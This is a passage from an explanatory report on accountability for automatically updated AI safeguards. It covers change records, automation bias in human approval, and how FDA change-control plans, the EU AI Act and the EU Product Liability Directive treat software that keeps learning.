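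A person can be responsible for an automatic change, but that person's decision came earlier and covered many changes at once. The decision needs its own record of what the software may change, which tests each change must pass, who can stop the process and when the permission ends. Without that record, investigators can trace a change only as far as the model that wrote the rule.

The automatic update is easier to trace in one respect, because a person can read rule 412 and see why it matched. If the first company had retrained a classifier, staff could trace the refusal to a round of training but probably not to a particular example. A company can therefore keep good records of changes it hardly controls, or carefully approve changes it can't later explain.

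The company can use the dates filter 31 was in force to identify others who may need help. If the filter wrongly refused 50 people a day, it wrongly refused about 390 before the rollback, though only one of them appealed. The company could rerun the blocked requests from those eight days on filter 30, have staff check the ones it allows, and contact the people affected. It can't do this if it has already deleted the requests to protect privacy. If it kept only the account, time and filter version for each refusal, it could notify everyone filter 31 refused without storing what they wrote, but this would include scammers the filter was right to refuse.

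Records are less useful for tracing an error when the decision depends partly on an outside supplier's model. SISF's operator, for example, could save each verdict and the name of the OpenAI model that produced it. But once OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, the operator can no longer rerun the request to see what went wrong.

### Whether human approval secures accountability

The first company records an approver's name on every update. The name alone doesn't settle who is responsible, because it shows that somebody agreed to the change but not that they were able to judge it.

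Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew were fully reliable.

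In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it.

This research concerns tasks such as monitoring instruments, so the size of the effect may differ for someone who approves filter updates. The conditions are similar, though. The approver may see a rule that a model wrote, evidence that a model labelled and a passing result from an automatic test. If all three are usually right, checking them soon feels like a waste of time.

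A company can't tell whether a manager is reviewing updates by counting how many of her approvals turn out well. If 2% of proposed updates are faulty, a manager who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. A better check is to add some deliberately faulty updates to the queue and block them from going live. Her approval adds real protection if she stops 18 out of 20, but if she stops only three, the company has little human control over updates even though it requires her approval.

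A poor approval process can also be unfair to the approver. Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputations of the system and the organization behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

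A safeguard's reviewer could end up in the same position. Suppose software writes hundreds of rules, as SISF does, and a manager gets one minute to approve each. If one of those rules blocks a dating agency, the record will show her name and when she approved it. She had the formal power to refuse the rule, but a minute wasn't enough time to test it.

Holding reviewers responsible can still help. In a second experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias than others. But they had other instruments to check, and accountability can only make people check what they are able to check. The person approving a filter update therefore needs the test results, a sample of requests that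 the old and new versions treat differently, and enough time to read them.

The organization decides how many updates each approver reviews, what the test covers and what happens to a manager who delays a release. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a similar argument about public bodies. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found evidence that people can't do what the policies expect. He argues that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from the institutions that adopt the algorithms to the staff who operate them. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

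Green's proposal, applied to a safeguard, would require a company to show that its reviewers catch faulty updates before it could cite their approval as a protection. The objection to holding the company responsible is that nobody in particular may then be responsible. A record can prevent this by naming the person who approved the update and the people who made the larger choices, such as how to design the test and how many updates to give each reviewer. Users and courts can then hold the company responsible, and the company can find out which of its decisions to change.

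### What companies publish

Outsiders rarely see change records, though they do see some enforcement totals. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the same period it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans.

Appeals amounted to 3.6% of bans, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The share of all bans that were wrong is unknown because most were never appealed. There would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, and 1,700 if every unappealed ban was right. This range assumes that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. Some appeals may also concern bans from before July, and some December bans may have led to appeals in January.

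The figures show that some people who appeal a ban get it reversed, but they can't show whether a change to a safeguard was responsible, because Anthropic doesn't separate the bans by cause. The total includes accounts that broke the company's rules on supported regions, which may have nothing to do with a misuse classifier. Anthropic also doesn't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, or state who decides the appeals.

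Appeals would be more informative if a company counted them by the version of the safeguard that led to each ban. Suppose filters 30 and 31 each led to 700 bans a week, and successful appeals rose from 3 to 12 after the switch to filter 31. The company still wouldn't know how many bans were wrongful, but the increase would be a good reason to examine the update.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's judgements on whether a model's combined protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It does not state which judgements must go to either body.

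### How the US regulates medical software that changes

Medical regulation is the most developed example of assigning responsibility for changes to AI before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. This works for a device that changes every few years but is slow for software that could improve every month.

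The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, distinguished two kinds of algorithm. A "locked" algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output later. Most of the AI software the FDA had authorized by then used locked algorithms.

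These terms describe whether an algorithm changes, not who decides on the change. The paper divides adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. The algorithm first learns how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases in its training data, and is updated when the new version goes into use. A person can intervene between the two stages, as in the document-sorting system with the "pending-review" queue. Such a system is adaptive in the FDA's sense, but its adaptation is human-supervised.

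The discussion paper was not binding, and the FDA thought it might need new legal powers to carry out the idea in full. Congress provided them in December 2022. The FDA can now authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device, and the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in such a plan. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The 2025 version recommends the same three parts, but the details below come from the December 2024 text.

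The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. "Improve the software" would be too vague. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It sets the passing standards before anyone sees the results. It should also state that the manufacturer will record any test failure it can't resolve and will not make the change that failed.

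In the third part, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how it will limit the risks. It considers the changes separately and together, because two changes that are harmless alone may interact badly.

### A plan for a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity (recall) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

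The FDA leaves the numbers open, so suppose the original sensitivity is 92% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer has to show that the new version's sensitivity is at least 90%. It tests the new version on 2,000 recorded emergencies and 10,000 recordings of stable patients:

| Measure | Original | New version | Required | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 stable recordings | 800 | 600 | A significant fall | Pass |
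| Emergencies detected among 2,000 | 1,840 | 1,835 | – | – |
| Sensitivity | 92.0% | 91.75% | – | – |
| Lower end of the 95% margin of error | – | 90.5% | At least 90% | Pass |

The manufacturer can release this version, update the label, inform users and record the change in its own files. Testing on fewer emergencies would not make approval easier, because a smaller sample widens the margin of error. With only 500 recorded emergencies, a version that detected 459 of them would have a similar measured sensitivity, 91.8%, but would fail because the lower end of its margin would be 89.4%.

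If the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, the manufacturer needs a new authorization before it can sell the software for that purpose, because the plan doesn't include it. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software carries out a planned change but has to use a different method from the one in the plan to decide which answers are correct. That change needs a new application too, even if the result is good. A manufacturer that ignores its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

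The guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, which partly addresses the gradual losses that SESG's release rule would allow. Each comparison makes up for a weakness that Feng, Emerson and Simon found in the other, but the margin could still let a device's performance decline gradually from that of its best version towards that of the original.

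### Automatic changes under a US plan

A PCCP can include changes that software makes automatically, changes that involve human action or review, or both, and it has to state which. It should also state how often updates will happen, and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital's device will adapt to its own patients. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on the possible updates and discuss their plans with the agency early.

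Automatic changes remain difficult in practice. *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, argues that the guidance does not fully support software that learns continuously. Manufacturers have to apply full design controls to each change, including tests of the entire device, and quality system rules require them to review and approve design changes. If software adjusted itself every hour, manufacturers would have to do all of this every hour. The firm suggests that they might be able to automate these checks, perhaps with a separate program that runs alongside the device.

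That burden is a disadvantage for manufacturers, but it also keeps someone answerable for each version. If a program carried out the checks, the manufacturer would be relying on the decision to trust that program, much as the second company in the earlier example relied on its head of safeguards. Unlike in that example, the FDA would have examined the arrangement first.

The FDA's plans do not apply to chatbot safeguards, such as a filter that stops dating scams, because the agency regulates products intended for medical purposes like diagnosis and treatment. A company could still write a similar plan for its own use. The table compares the patient monitor's plan with a hypothetical one for automatic fraud rules.

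| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Retrain on more data from the same kinds of signal | Add rules that block close matches to a known scam request, with at most 50 rules at once and a 24-hour limit on each |
| Modification Protocol | Reduce false alarms and keep sensitivity within 2 points of the original | Activate a rule only if the full set blocks no more than 10 of 5,000 harmless requests, including requests from real dating agencies |
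| Impact Assessment | Compare the harm of missed emergencies with the benefit of fewer false alarms | Compare the harm of wrongful refusals with the harm of scams that get through overnight |

The plan for the fraud filter would only need to define what the software may do in response to the next scam, without predicting the scam. But two features of the medical model are hard to copy. Patients don't change their symptoms to deceive a monitor, so a test set stays useful longer. A regulator also has to accept a medical plan before the manufacturer can use it, while a chat company could approve its own plan and relax it whenever it became inconvenient. An outside auditor with a dated copy of the plan could at least see when the company had relaxed it.

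### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, including systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024). Most of the Act's detailed duties, however, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery.

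Four of the Act's provisions matter most for a high-risk system that changes.

Under Article 43, a provider must assess whether its system meets the Act's requirements before release. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. This resembles a PCCP, but for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no regulator has to accept the plan of changes beforehand.

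Article 15 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. The detector that retrained on its own labels and the guardrail loosened by one-sided complaints are both examples of such loops. Article 15 also requires measures against poisoning, where appropriate.

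Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent this bias, so awareness alone is a weak protection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of a system in use, but it does not require a person to approve each update. A moderator who can overturn any refusal may satisfy much of Article 14, even if the filter retrains every night without anyone's approval. A company that cites the Act's human oversight rules has therefore not shown that its system's adaptation is human-supervised.

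Finally, Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. One reason, given in Recital 155 of the Act's explanatory preamble (AI Act Explorer), is that some systems continue to learn. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a system rejects a job applicant, the log of that decision could then still exist when the applicant complains.

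These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union adopted amendments in July 2026 that postponed them. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Many older guides still give the original dates, but the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks what was added and deleted.

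Whether a safeguard falls under the high-risk rules depends on its use. A filter that blocks dating scams in a general chatbot is normally outside them. If a company builds the same filter into a tool that ranks job applicants, the filter becomes part of a high-risk system, and the provider must include it in the assessment. A misuse monitor could itself be high-risk if an employer uses it to evaluate staff behaviour. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify who must approve a classifier update.

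### Liability for products that keep learning

The AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, determines who pays when a defective product harms someone. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including software used over the internet.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manager's conscientious review of the update is therefore no defence. For some kinds of harm, this makes the organization legally answerable whoever approved the change.

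Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. A company could not avoid liability by arguing that no person wrote the rule that caused the harm.

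Under the directive, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They cannot use that defence if the defect comes from a software update within their control. They also cannot use it if they failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, so leaving a safeguard frozen does not protect them from liability.

A manufacturer has another defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. It is unlikely to cover a refusal that a test on a few real dating agencies would have revealed.

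The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. The dating agency's owner could not use it to recover lost business. Someone who suffered a medically recognized injury after a filter refused a request for help in a crisis might have a claim, but would have to prove that the filter was defective and that the refusal caused the injury. If a company buys its guardrail from a specialist supplier, the supplier can also be liable for a defective component.

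These cases would depend heavily on change records. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that can't show which version refused the request, what changed in that version and how staff tested it may find it hard to defend even a safeguard that worked correctly.
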